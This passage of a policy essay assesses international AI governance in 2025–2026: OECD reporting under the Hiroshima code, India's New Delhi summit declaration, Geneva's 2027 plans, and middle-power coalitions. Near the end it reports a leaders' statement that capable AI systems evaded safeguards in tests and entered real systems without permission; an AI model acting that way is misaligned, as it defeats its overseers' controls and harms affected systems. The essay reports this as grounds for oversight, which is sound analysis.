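OpenAI wrote roughly one page, explaining that it rates models by their dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. OpenAI also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it accepts, those it must reduce and those it considers unacceptable. It listed eight areas of concern, from help with biological attacks to unfair treatment of some groups of users.

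Anthropic answered in one sentence, which directed readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. The company referred to the hub in 36 of its 39 answers.

According to OpenAI's answer, some risks are supposed to halt development as well as release. The answer does not explain what a model would have to do to receive a "High" rating, whether any model had received one, or who decides that safeguards are sufficient. It mentions "defined risk thresholds" without stating them. Readers would have to look for these details in OpenAI's separate safety framework.

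Anthropic's answer contains no information about risk itself, only a reference to the company's hub. Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so someone who reads the 2025 report in 2027 may find a different answer from the one the company gave. The OECD wanted yearly reports partly so that people could follow changes, and this makes that difficult.

The length of a company's answers on the OECD's form is a poor guide to how well it manages risk. Anthropic gave shorter answers than OpenAI, but in July 2026 it received the Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade, partly for transparency. It had apparently put its effort into its own website instead of the OECD's form.

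Both companies also answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. The form required no further detail, so readers cannot tell how many incidents there were or what either company did about them. OpenAI gave more detail about outside testing. It named METR, Apollo Research and the American and British institutes as partners, and reported that more than 100 external testers had examined its model GPT-4o before launch. An outsider could check those claims with the testers.

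### Version 2.0 and the turn to smaller firms

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. The OECD (2026) describes a simpler form with separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications and organisations that only use AI, so each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. Under the first version, TELUS Digital, a supplier, had marked several sections as not applicable. The OECD also added questions about AI agents and let organisations refer to tools in its online catalogue.

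The new version was meant mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, and the OECD published 55 names. By 30 November 2026, 20 of the 55 had a new report on the list. Mistral had promised one but not yet delivered it.

The new version attracted 19 first-time reporting organisations in 2026. Ten of them were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. No French organisation had reported in 2025, when Japan had the largest group, with nine of the 25 reporting organisations. Organisations seem to join when their own government is promoting the framework, which is evidence that a host has influence, at least over companies at home.

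Large American model developers submitted five of the 25 reports in 2025 and four of the 35 in 2026, so the framework has become less focused on frontier AI. A transport company's account of how it uses AI may help other transport companies, but it contains little about the dangers of advanced models.

The questions for model developers may have improved, however. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of corporate disclosure, notes that structured questions have replaced open-ended ones, which makes answers easier to compare. The new form covers systemic risks with indicative thresholds and invites organisations to describe uses of their systems that could pose intolerable risks. This is closer to the Seoul commitments than anything in the first version.

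Saeri and colleagues also identify a serious gap in the form, which does not ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could complete it by describing its process for managing risk without naming any risk the process had found. This matters because companies tend to prefer discussing less controversial risks. Among 200 of the world's largest listed companies, 85 percent of those that develop general-purpose AI publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged that AI might pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

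On balance, version 2.0 has broadened the framework without making it less detailed for model developers, but it has done little to make them prove what they write. The new format also makes the 2026 reports harder to compare with those of 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next analysis. That analysis will have to separate changes in what companies do from changes in what the OECD asked them.

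### The Friends Group

Japan also launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to build government support for the code. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported an early membership of more than 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and an associated Partners Community included 38 companies and other organisations. Members support the spirit of the process but take on no obligations.

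Thirty-four of the 66 members sent representatives to a meeting in Tokyo that month, and nine countries sent ministers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The meeting ended with an action plan for the year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Participation in the plan's projects is voluntary.

Some of the projects could help the code spread. Singapore and Japan planned to compare it with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance, to show companies where the two overlap. Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD to collect views from the region. SaferAI, the French organisation that scored companies' safety frameworks, offered a workshop on estimating large-scale risks from frontier AI.

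Other entries describe what organisations were doing anyway. Anthropic listed its Transparency Hub, Google its model documentation, and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI a website it had already set up. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, one of the first organisations to report to the OECD, promised a working paper on how the framework fits schools. Much of the plan is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. It also contains few deadlines and no procedure for reporting whether members finished their projects.

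The group still gives Japan regular contact with governments outside the G7, some of which are writing their first AI rules. But companies in several member countries cannot submit reports. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD let organisations from every member country submit them, which would be an easy way to make membership more useful.

### Whether reporting changed anything inside companies

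Most of the evidence that reporting changed practice comes from the companies themselves. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, usually the people who had written the answers. Many said the work had brought departments together and helped them agree who was responsible for what. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications relays similar feedback in *Reporting Framework*.

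Such accounts are plausible, since several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate their departments, which suggests that the questionnaire led colleagues to talk who had not done so before. But the interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts, and people who have spent weeks on a report have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Some said they had mainly rearranged information that was already public. The effect was probably greatest at companies that had to collect new information, and weakest at leading developers with extensive published policies.

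Better coordination is also a modest result. It may lead to safer models, but it does not itself add a safeguard or delay a release.

Companies have limited the pressure that reports could put on them. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could drive organisations away from a voluntary scheme, and that audits might belong elsewhere. This concern is reasonable, but if nobody compares the reports, a company's reputation will depend little on how careful it is.

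Saeri and colleagues compare today's AI disclosure with the early years of climate reporting. Companies first reported their emissions inconsistently. A common voluntary format followed in 2017, and governments later made parts of it compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

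Defenders of the OECD framework can fairly regard it as the voluntary stage of a similar sequence, but the British cuts followed a legal requirement. Emissions are measured in tonnes, which an auditor can check, and AI safety has no comparable unit. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that companies sometimes disclose instead of changing what they do. CAIDP, although it belongs to the Partners Community, told the G7 in 2025 that voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments should turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

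Researchers could look for changes without relying on interviews by comparing the 2025 and 2026 reports of the 16 organisations that reported in both years. They could check whether a company that described a safeguard as planned in 2025 described it as working in 2026, and then ask the company for evidence.

### How the framework fares on the five tests

Governments have returned to the framework more reliably than to most results of AI summits. Successive G7 presidencies have adopted it, and the OECD gives it a permanent office that does not depend on Japan. It has also reached beyond the G7. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) records that the OECD and Japan held a session on it with Infosys and Microsoft at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

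Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *HAIP Handbook* (2025) turns the framework's questions into a practical guide, with worksheets, for organisations setting up their own AI governance. Researchers at MIT included the framework's reports in their study of corporate disclosure. There is less evidence that buyers use the reports to choose between suppliers, although that was one of the main hopes. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts, which would give companies a commercial reason to write one.

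The evidence that reporting has changed how firms behave is weak, for the reasons above. It is strongest for firms that had no organised way of managing AI risks before they filled in the form, and few of those firms build the most dangerous models.

There is also little checking of whether the reports are accurate. Universities and think tanks have read them closely, but can judge only whether the answers are clear. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what they found. The OECD could ask for this information without inspecting companies itself.

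American companies kept reporting after their government turned against global AI governance. As with the Seoul commitments, they did not need Washington's permission, and the framework required nothing that Washington was likely to oppose. But the American government never left the G7 or the OECD, so the framework has not been tested without American membership. China has been outside the framework from the start, so the reports cover only one side of the competition that most worries governments.

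## India's 2026 summit: wide endorsement and the place of safety in it

Chinese developers cannot take part in the OECD framework, and only ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. India sought much wider support when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration. The text does not contain the word "safety", so it is a good test of whether a host has to weaken a text to win wide support.

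### What India wanted and who came

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series that began in Britain in 2023. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the summit as a bid to help write international norms on AI before American companies or European regulators settled them. India presented itself as between the EU's binding rules and the American rejection of global governance. CPPR places India closer to the American side because it emphasised opportunity over risk and did not promote binding regulation.

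The government also wanted investment. Investments announced around the summit came to more than $200 billion, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The conglomerate Reliance alone pledged $110 billion over seven years. India also set a target of 100,000 publicly supported AI chips by the end of 2026, up from about 38,000.

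About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and 22 sent a head of state or government. Singh and colleagues estimate attendance at 600,000, twice Brookings's figure. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came. The event had more than 300 exhibitors, and Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

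China endorsed the declaration but was less visible at the summit, which fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, China's main holiday. The technology leaders whom CPPR lists all work for American-owned companies. China's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it was closely involved.

Campaigners and researchers from poorer countries received help to attend. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and human rights groups, supported 52 civil society leaders, mostly from Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Asia. However, they had less access to the main decision-makers. Chief executives had a round table and national leaders a plenary session, but CPPR notes that civil society and labour groups had no comparable platform.

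### What the declaration contains

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text, which has fewer than 1,000 words. It is organised around seven pillars, which India called *chakras*:

- Democratising AI resources: affordable access to computing, connectivity and other foundations of AI.
- Economic growth and social good: spreading AI applications that work.
- Secure and trusted AI.
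- Science: wider access to AI for research.
- Access for social empowerment: using AI to improve services and participation.
- Human capital: education, retraining and AI literacy.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: AI systems that use less energy.

Only the third pillar is about what might go wrong. Its endorsers agree that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to gaining the technology's benefits. They consider it important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". They also recognise the value of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest.

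This passage does not specify a danger, a type of model or anyone who should act. The words "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration. A government could endorse the passage whether it feared AI-designed diseases or only wanted customers to trust online banking.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the endorsed text. For most of the initiatives launched at the summit, the endorsers "take note", a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor support. They mainly undertake to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity and to remain committed to their "shared aspirations", and nobody could check whether a government had done either.

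### From 88 endorsers to 92

Published counts of endorsers differ because more joined after the summit ended. On 21 February the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and the same two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave a total of 91 in the second half of March. The foreign ministry lists 90 countries and the two organisations, for a total of 92. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala are on its list but not on the embassy's.

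Governments could add their names later because endorsing required nothing of them. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Their signatures are some evidence of India's diplomatic reach, but it is hard to think of a demanding commitment on AI that all four would accept.

### Why the United States endorsed it

Natorski attributes the American refusal to sign in Paris to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", neither of which appears in the New Delhi Declaration. Legal form explains less of the difference in the American response, since both texts were voluntary.

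India's drafters seem to have chosen their words carefully. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that this group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", but the declaration refers to a "Trusted AI Commons". The theme of inclusion became "access for social empowerment". India may have made these changes to win American support, though other governments could have asked for them too.

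Governments finished negotiating the security passage before national leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, contains the final passage word for word. That draft was already a revision, so governments may have removed stronger language earlier.

Relations between India and the United States also mattered. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, during the summit, and refusing India's text in the same week would have been awkward for the United States. Fortune (2026) interpreted India's joining as a significant warming of relations after friction over its purchases of discounted Russian oil.

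Britain's endorsement is harder to explain by the text's content. The New Delhi text contains nothing on institutions for global governance and very little on security, the subjects Britain complained about in Paris. Davies's view is that Britain and the United States refused the Paris text because it was empty, but a year later both endorsed one at least as empty, which weakens that explanation.

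India could probably have kept one firm sentence on severe risks without losing American support. A sentence supporting tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons would have matched the remit of CAISI, the American government's own centre. Some of the text's weakness on safety may therefore reflect the priorities of India or other governments more than the need to secure an American signature.

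### Safety in four summit texts

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the texts of the four summits. The table lists their count for each text, along with one safety passage and the number of endorsers.

| Summit | Endorsers | References to AI safety | One safety passage, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries, the EU | 15 | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intends it |
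| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries, the EU | 14 | Governments support AI safety institutes and cooperation on safety research |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU, the African Union Commission | 6 | The benefits of AI depend on advancing trust and safety; the two earlier summits were essential to cooperation |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU, a UN fund | 0 | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI is the basis for trust and for social and economic benefits |

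The Bletchley passage describes a danger and its source. At Seoul, governments turned to institutions that could study the danger. The Paris passage keeps the word "safety" and the link to the earlier meetings but makes safety a condition for enjoying AI's benefits. The New Delhi passage follows the structure of the Paris one but replaces "safety" with "secure" and "robust" and doesn't mention the previous summits.

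Governments thus kept the idea that people will not use AI they distrust. They dropped catastrophic harm, the focus on the most capable models, and the safety institutes. They softened the rest to "potential security aspects", which could mean almost anything from stolen passwords to an attack on a power grid.

The counts exaggerate the decline a little, because the British meeting was called the AI Safety Summit and each mention of its name added to the total. A short text also has less room to repeat a term. But the content of the passages changed in the same direction.

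Wider agreement can produce weaker texts because each additional government is another that might reject a clause. Suppose a host removes any clause that a single government rejects, and each government has a 2 percent chance of rejecting a given clause. With 10 governments, the clause survives 82 percent of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>). With 28 governments, the figure falls to 57 percent, and with 90 it falls to 16 percent.

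Governments do not object at random, and some objections matter more than others. The United States and China both endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so including both great powers did not always require a weak text. The Seoul declaration had far fewer endorsers but was not much more demanding. The texts weakened most on safety after the American administration changed, while the summits were also opening up to more countries. Four summits are too few to separate the two causes, but India wanted both American support and about 90 endorsers in 2026 and ended up with very little on safety.

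### The initiatives launched alongside the declaration

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a government web page, lists twelve documents from the summit, including the declaration. Some deal with skills, climate and child safety. Four initiatives are most relevant to lasting cooperation on AI.

| Initiative | Purpose | Backing | Organisation and first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons | Sharing tools for testing AI | 22 countries and UNICEF | Small secretariat in India; steering group due to meet twice a year; call for tools in early 2026 |
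| Global AI Impact Commons | Sharing examples of AI that works | Noted in the declaration | Collection of case studies; long-term home and funding still needed in April 2026 |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research resources | Noted in the declaration | Voluntary links between research institutions |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Reporting on AI use; testing in more languages | 13 companies | Reports on use due by the next summit |

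Most published accounts of the four initiatives date from the summit or the two months after it. They are better evidence of how the initiatives were supposed to work than of whether anyone uses them.

The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to the technical work of the AI institutes. Its framework describes an open collection of benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Countries can take what they need and adapt it to their own rules. CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. CPPR calls the secretariat light-touch but gives no budget or staff numbers.

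The commons was not ready when leaders endorsed the declaration. At a session in New Delhi, the OECD, the UK AI Security Institute, Mistral AI and others invited developers to submit open-source tools for the "upcoming" commons by 31 March 2026. The OECD also planned to publish the selected tools in its own catalogue. That makes the tools more likely to remain available if the Indian secretariat shuts down, but it also makes it less clear what the commons adds to the catalogue.

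The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of projects that use AI. Each entry describes a project's results, partners, costs and technical needs in a standard format, so that officials can judge whether it would work in their own country. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that organisations are now piloting in Africa, where some legal systems also descend from English common law. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection could become an unreliable archive without continuous editing, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also recommend adding projects that failed. Carnegie India helped build the commons, so its doubts about the collection's future are more credible than its praise.

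The science network's broad aims include exchanging good practice, pooling resources and helping researchers find funding, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It is meant to connect existing research programmes, so its own effect may be hard to detect even if it succeeds.

The company commitments had thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. The companies promised to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such studies in 2025, so for them the promise was shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth.

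The second commitment, on languages, could do more for safety. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. The institutes' joint tests had found that safeguards often worked less well outside English, so better testing might expose weaknesses. However, the wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* concerns the "effectiveness" of AI across languages and leaves companies flexibility over methods. A company could therefore test how well its model writes Hindi without testing whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language.

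Fortune called the two promises "a pair of safety commitments", which is generous. Neither contains anything like the Seoul promises on thresholds and stopping.

Support was also much lower for documents that described specific action. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, but only 22 backed the Trusted AI Commons. A charter on spreading access to AI had 25 endorsers, including international organisations, and principles on retraining workers had 24. India intended countries to choose the initiatives that suited them, and small governments have few officials to spare. Even so, these lower figures are a better guide to how many states were interested in working together than the declaration's total.

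### Whether India moved the agenda or widened it

By one account, India led international cooperation away from safety. Singh and colleagues welcome the change, writing that the summit made development a legitimate basis for cooperation rather than a concern to take up after safety. Critics see it as a loss. CPPR quotes Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits produce "techno-solutionist narratives and soft governance instruments" without meaningful action. The summit brings leaders and developers together only once a year, so time spent on investment leaves less for discussing dangerous capabilities.

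Richer countries had begun the shift away from safety that India's text completed. In Paris, governments more than halved the references to safety. Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name days later, and the American institute and the network then did the same.

The opposite account starts from the fact that most governments lack computing power, trained staff or test data in their own languages. Without these, they cannot do much about AI risks, whatever text their leaders sign. The Trusted AI Commons could help such governments start testing. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), who attended for an alliance that promotes open technology, praised the summit for concentrating on the needs of developing economies. The Asia Group argues that avoiding prescriptive rules made it easier for a wide range of countries to help shape norms.

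The summit also gave people who work on safety a place to meet. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report there, and Singapore announced plans for a second exchange among safety researchers. Brookings reports that many technical discussions were about how hard it is to test models that already score extremely well on existing benchmarks. Delegates who came for other reasons could hear about this work, which is an advantage of a large and mixed event.

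The list of endorsers supports the second account less than India might have hoped. It includes all 27 EU members, which make up almost a third of the countries, but only 12 of Africa's 54 states, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa. An agenda of access and development did not bring in most of Africa, the continent with the most to gain from it. Some governments may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to content, such as slow approval at home, but Europe contributed as much to the growth in endorsements since Bletchley as the poorest countries did.

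Access and safety could have been addressed together. Weak safeguards in Kiswahili are both a safety problem and a problem of unequal access, and shared testing tools would help with both. India's initiatives reflect this connection better than its declaration does. The main omission is severe risk from the most capable models. Such risk would also affect developing countries, which have even less power than Europe to prevent it.

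### What passed to Switzerland

Three weeks before the New Delhi summit, the Swiss government offered to host the next one. Its officials had prepared with India and secured the money, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin confirmed the plan during the Indian summit, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*).

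The Geneva AI Summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe" has returned, but it describes how AI is used, whereas the Bletchley warning was about the models themselves.

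Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is directing the summit. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, expected it to succeed despite this rather small budget. The sum may cover a good conference, but it could not pay for continuing model testing. Sponsors will add money, and the government has promised that they will not influence the agenda or the political results.

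Switzerland has consulted widely for a two-day event. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) draws on a round table and 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. The organisers sent it to a Swiss government forum on 13 April, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. Contributors are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal came from a company or a government. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announces a series of preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

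Rösti has kept part of India's agenda. In July 2026 he said that the inclusion of developing countries would be one of Switzerland's themes and that AI governance had to become operational (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

Some Swiss politicians want much more. In his column *Parldigi direkt*, the Green member of parliament Andrey (2026) calls for an international basis for handling extreme AI risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent testing, since developers still mostly examine their own models, and suggests that a Swiss cybersecurity institute could do it. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion asking for this level of ambition and the funding it requires. The government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

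Singh and colleagues propose a similar body, modelled on CERN, that would audit AI models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do it themselves. Gianotti's experience would be useful here. But the United States opposes new institutions for AI governance, and an auditor would need developers to grant access to their models. A voluntary testing service would have a better chance than an inspectorate, at least at first.

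The companies' deadline may be the most useful result of India's summit for Geneva, because the Swiss hosts can ask each of the thirteen signatories what it has published. They could also ask India how many countries use the Trusted AI Commons. Neither the Federal Council's August announcement nor BAKOM's page mentions a review of earlier promises.

### New Delhi by the five tests

There is little sign so far that the summit has changed conduct. No developer has publicly linked a safety decision to the declaration, which did not ask for one. India signed the summit's principles on resource-efficient AI, but Singh and colleagues found in April 2026 that it still had no binding national rules on the water and energy that data centres use. They expect the centres' annual water use to rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030.

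The declaration contains nothing to check, and nobody has the job of checking any of the companies' promises. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has published a report on how people use its AI, but they will find it much harder to judge whether its language tests are any good.

The summit series recurs reliably and has hosts for 2027 and 2028. However, each host has changed the theme, so the meetings have not built up a common programme. India's own initiatives depend more on what happens between summits. A steering group that meets twice a year could keep the Trusted AI Commons going if India keeps paying for the secretariat.

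The two commons could become useful. Their best chance is probably through organisations that already have users, such as the OECD, because a collection of tools has little value if officials do not know it exists. Negotiators may also reuse the declaration's agreed language in later talks, but for wording on severe AI risks they will have to go back to the Bletchley Declaration.

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, so it is weak evidence of whether cooperation can survive without a great power. The Trusted AI Commons is better evidence, because 22 countries backed it without the United States. They include Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, which all already have public bodies that test AI. These five have enough expertise to fill the commons with good tools without American help.

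## Canada and the proposals for a coalition of middle powers

India got 90 countries to endorse a text that committed them to almost nothing. A smaller group could demand more of its members, and in 2026 several governments tried to form one. Canada looked like a natural leader because its prime minister, Mark Carney, had made cooperation among middle powers a theme of his foreign policy. But almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, which may stay outside any such coalition.

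### Canada's record before 2026

Canada has plenty of experience in AI diplomacy. It launched the Global Partnership on AI with France, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, works in Montreal. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Per year, that is about a tenth of what Britain gave its institute. The smaller budget may help explain why Canada contributed translation and analysis to the network's joint tests but is not on record as having run a model. In July 2025, Canada joined the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

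Canada also held the G7 presidency in 2025. At their June summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders adopted a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that dealt mainly with helping governments and small companies adopt AI, and with the technology's demand for energy. It contained no commitment to test frontier models. In December, G7 ministers meeting in Canada backed the OECD reporting framework, so the presidency continued earlier work but added little on safety.

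Japan's G7 presidency two years earlier had produced the Hiroshima code in about five months, when the American administration was sympathetic. The administration Canada faced disliked the subject, and a G7 host can rarely get a text that the group's largest member opposes. Canada's choice of theme may also have reflected its own economic priorities.

### Carney's case for coalitions formed issue by issue

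Carney set out an alternative at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said the rules-based international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition", and that countries could not wait for it to recover. He argued that great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and that a middle power negotiating alone with one of them would do so from weakness.

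He proposed building a separate coalition for each issue, with partners who had enough in common to act together. A country could join one group on minerals and another on defence without agreeing with every partner about everything. Pooling money would also be cheaper than each country protecting itself alone. Zuk Avina, in *The UK and Canada*, calls this minilateralism, the use of small coalitions to deal with specific problems alongside bodies such as the UN.

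Carney mentioned AI only briefly in the speech. He said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant powers and the largest cloud companies. He was more worried about dependence than safety, and the two concerns can conflict, because customers want reliable access to the best models as soon as they come out, while a coalition concerned with safety must sometimes be willing to go without a model until someone has tested it.

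Zuk Avina argues that Britain and Canada should lead such coalitions, and that the coalitions should not oppose the United States or China. Her examples include a British meeting of more than 40 countries on reopening the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and Carney's offer in March 2026 to "broker a bridge" between the EU and a Pacific trade bloc. Both are good evidence that the two countries can bring others together, but weaker evidence that the resulting groups can change what a great power or a large company does.

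### The Ottawa meeting of June 2026

In mid-June 2026, policy advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report. Journalists could report what people said but could attribute only Bengio's opening remarks, which he gave by video. He told the meeting that Canada had much to gain from AI but could lose a great deal if others used it unsafely, maliciously or "to dominate us economically".

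According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers wanted middle powers to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from both the United States and China. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in developing AI capabilities, because Canada did not have the bargaining chips to back it up. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition to acquire them. An adviser also complained that the Davos speech had led to little meaningful follow-up.

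A week earlier, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, which no middle power could have brought about.

Another speaker, who had recently visited California, reported that many people working on frontier models were very worried about the pace of development, did not regard the American government as a reliable partner on safety, and wanted middle powers to step in. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous. The speaker also campaigns for regulation, and so was likely to meet people who favour it. However, the account is consistent with other evidence, as employees of several developers have publicly asked governments to plan for a slowdown.

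Carney was less set on leaving the Americans out than the advisers in Ottawa were. At the G7 summit in France that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks, and BetaKit notes that Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. He may have thought that a group with authority over American companies would need Washington's help.

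Three months later Carney signed an international call for stronger control of frontier AI. It was the kind of joint demand the Ottawa advisers had hoped for, but Norway and Finland, not Canada, had organised it.

### What a coalition of customers could demand

Some invented figures help in assessing the adviser's remark about a pause. Suppose ten countries could each require an independent test before a developer sells its new model there. Each market is worth $1 billion to the developer, while the test and the resulting delay would cost it $3.5 billion. The developer would leave a single market rather than take the test, but any four countries acting together could make it take the test, because leaving their markets would cost it $4 billion.

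The developer will also consider whether the governments will hold firm. If each government independently has a 50 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least four hold firm is 83 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, the figure falls to 35 percent. Every government has a reason to give in, because its hospitals and companies would go without the model while its neighbours bought it. Meetings that make each government more confident that the others will hold firm can therefore increase the group's influence, even if no new country joins.

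A pause is a much bigger demand. If the developer expects to lose $50 billion by falling behind its rivals, all ten markets together are worth too little to make it pause. By this reasoning, a coalition has a fair chance of getting developers to accept tests, incident reports and better documentation, but almost no chance of getting them to pause.

Washington could upset even the first calculation by threatening tariffs on countries that restrict American models. This threat is Leicht's main reason for doubting that middle powers can influence frontier development. Coalition members could share the cost of retaliation, but they would have to agree how in advance.

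### The September call for control of frontier AI

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders after a series of warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to the arms industry. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three weapons companies had said they were losing control of their products.

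Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN in New York. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had got around safeguards in tests, exploited weaknesses and entered real systems without permission. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
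2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

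The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the number of signatories as 22 leaders from 20 countries. They included two Finnish leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

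Thirteen of the original 22 signatories were from Europe, including the leaders of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others represented Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This mix fits Carney's idea of choosing partners by issue better than his reference to like-minded democracies, as several of these governments are not democratic. South Africa had not endorsed India's declaration in February, but it was willing to sign this text about severe risks.

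Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The original list included only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, and five of the ten members of the network of institutes. The absence of Britain and France matters because their institutes have much of the expertise that independent evaluation would require.

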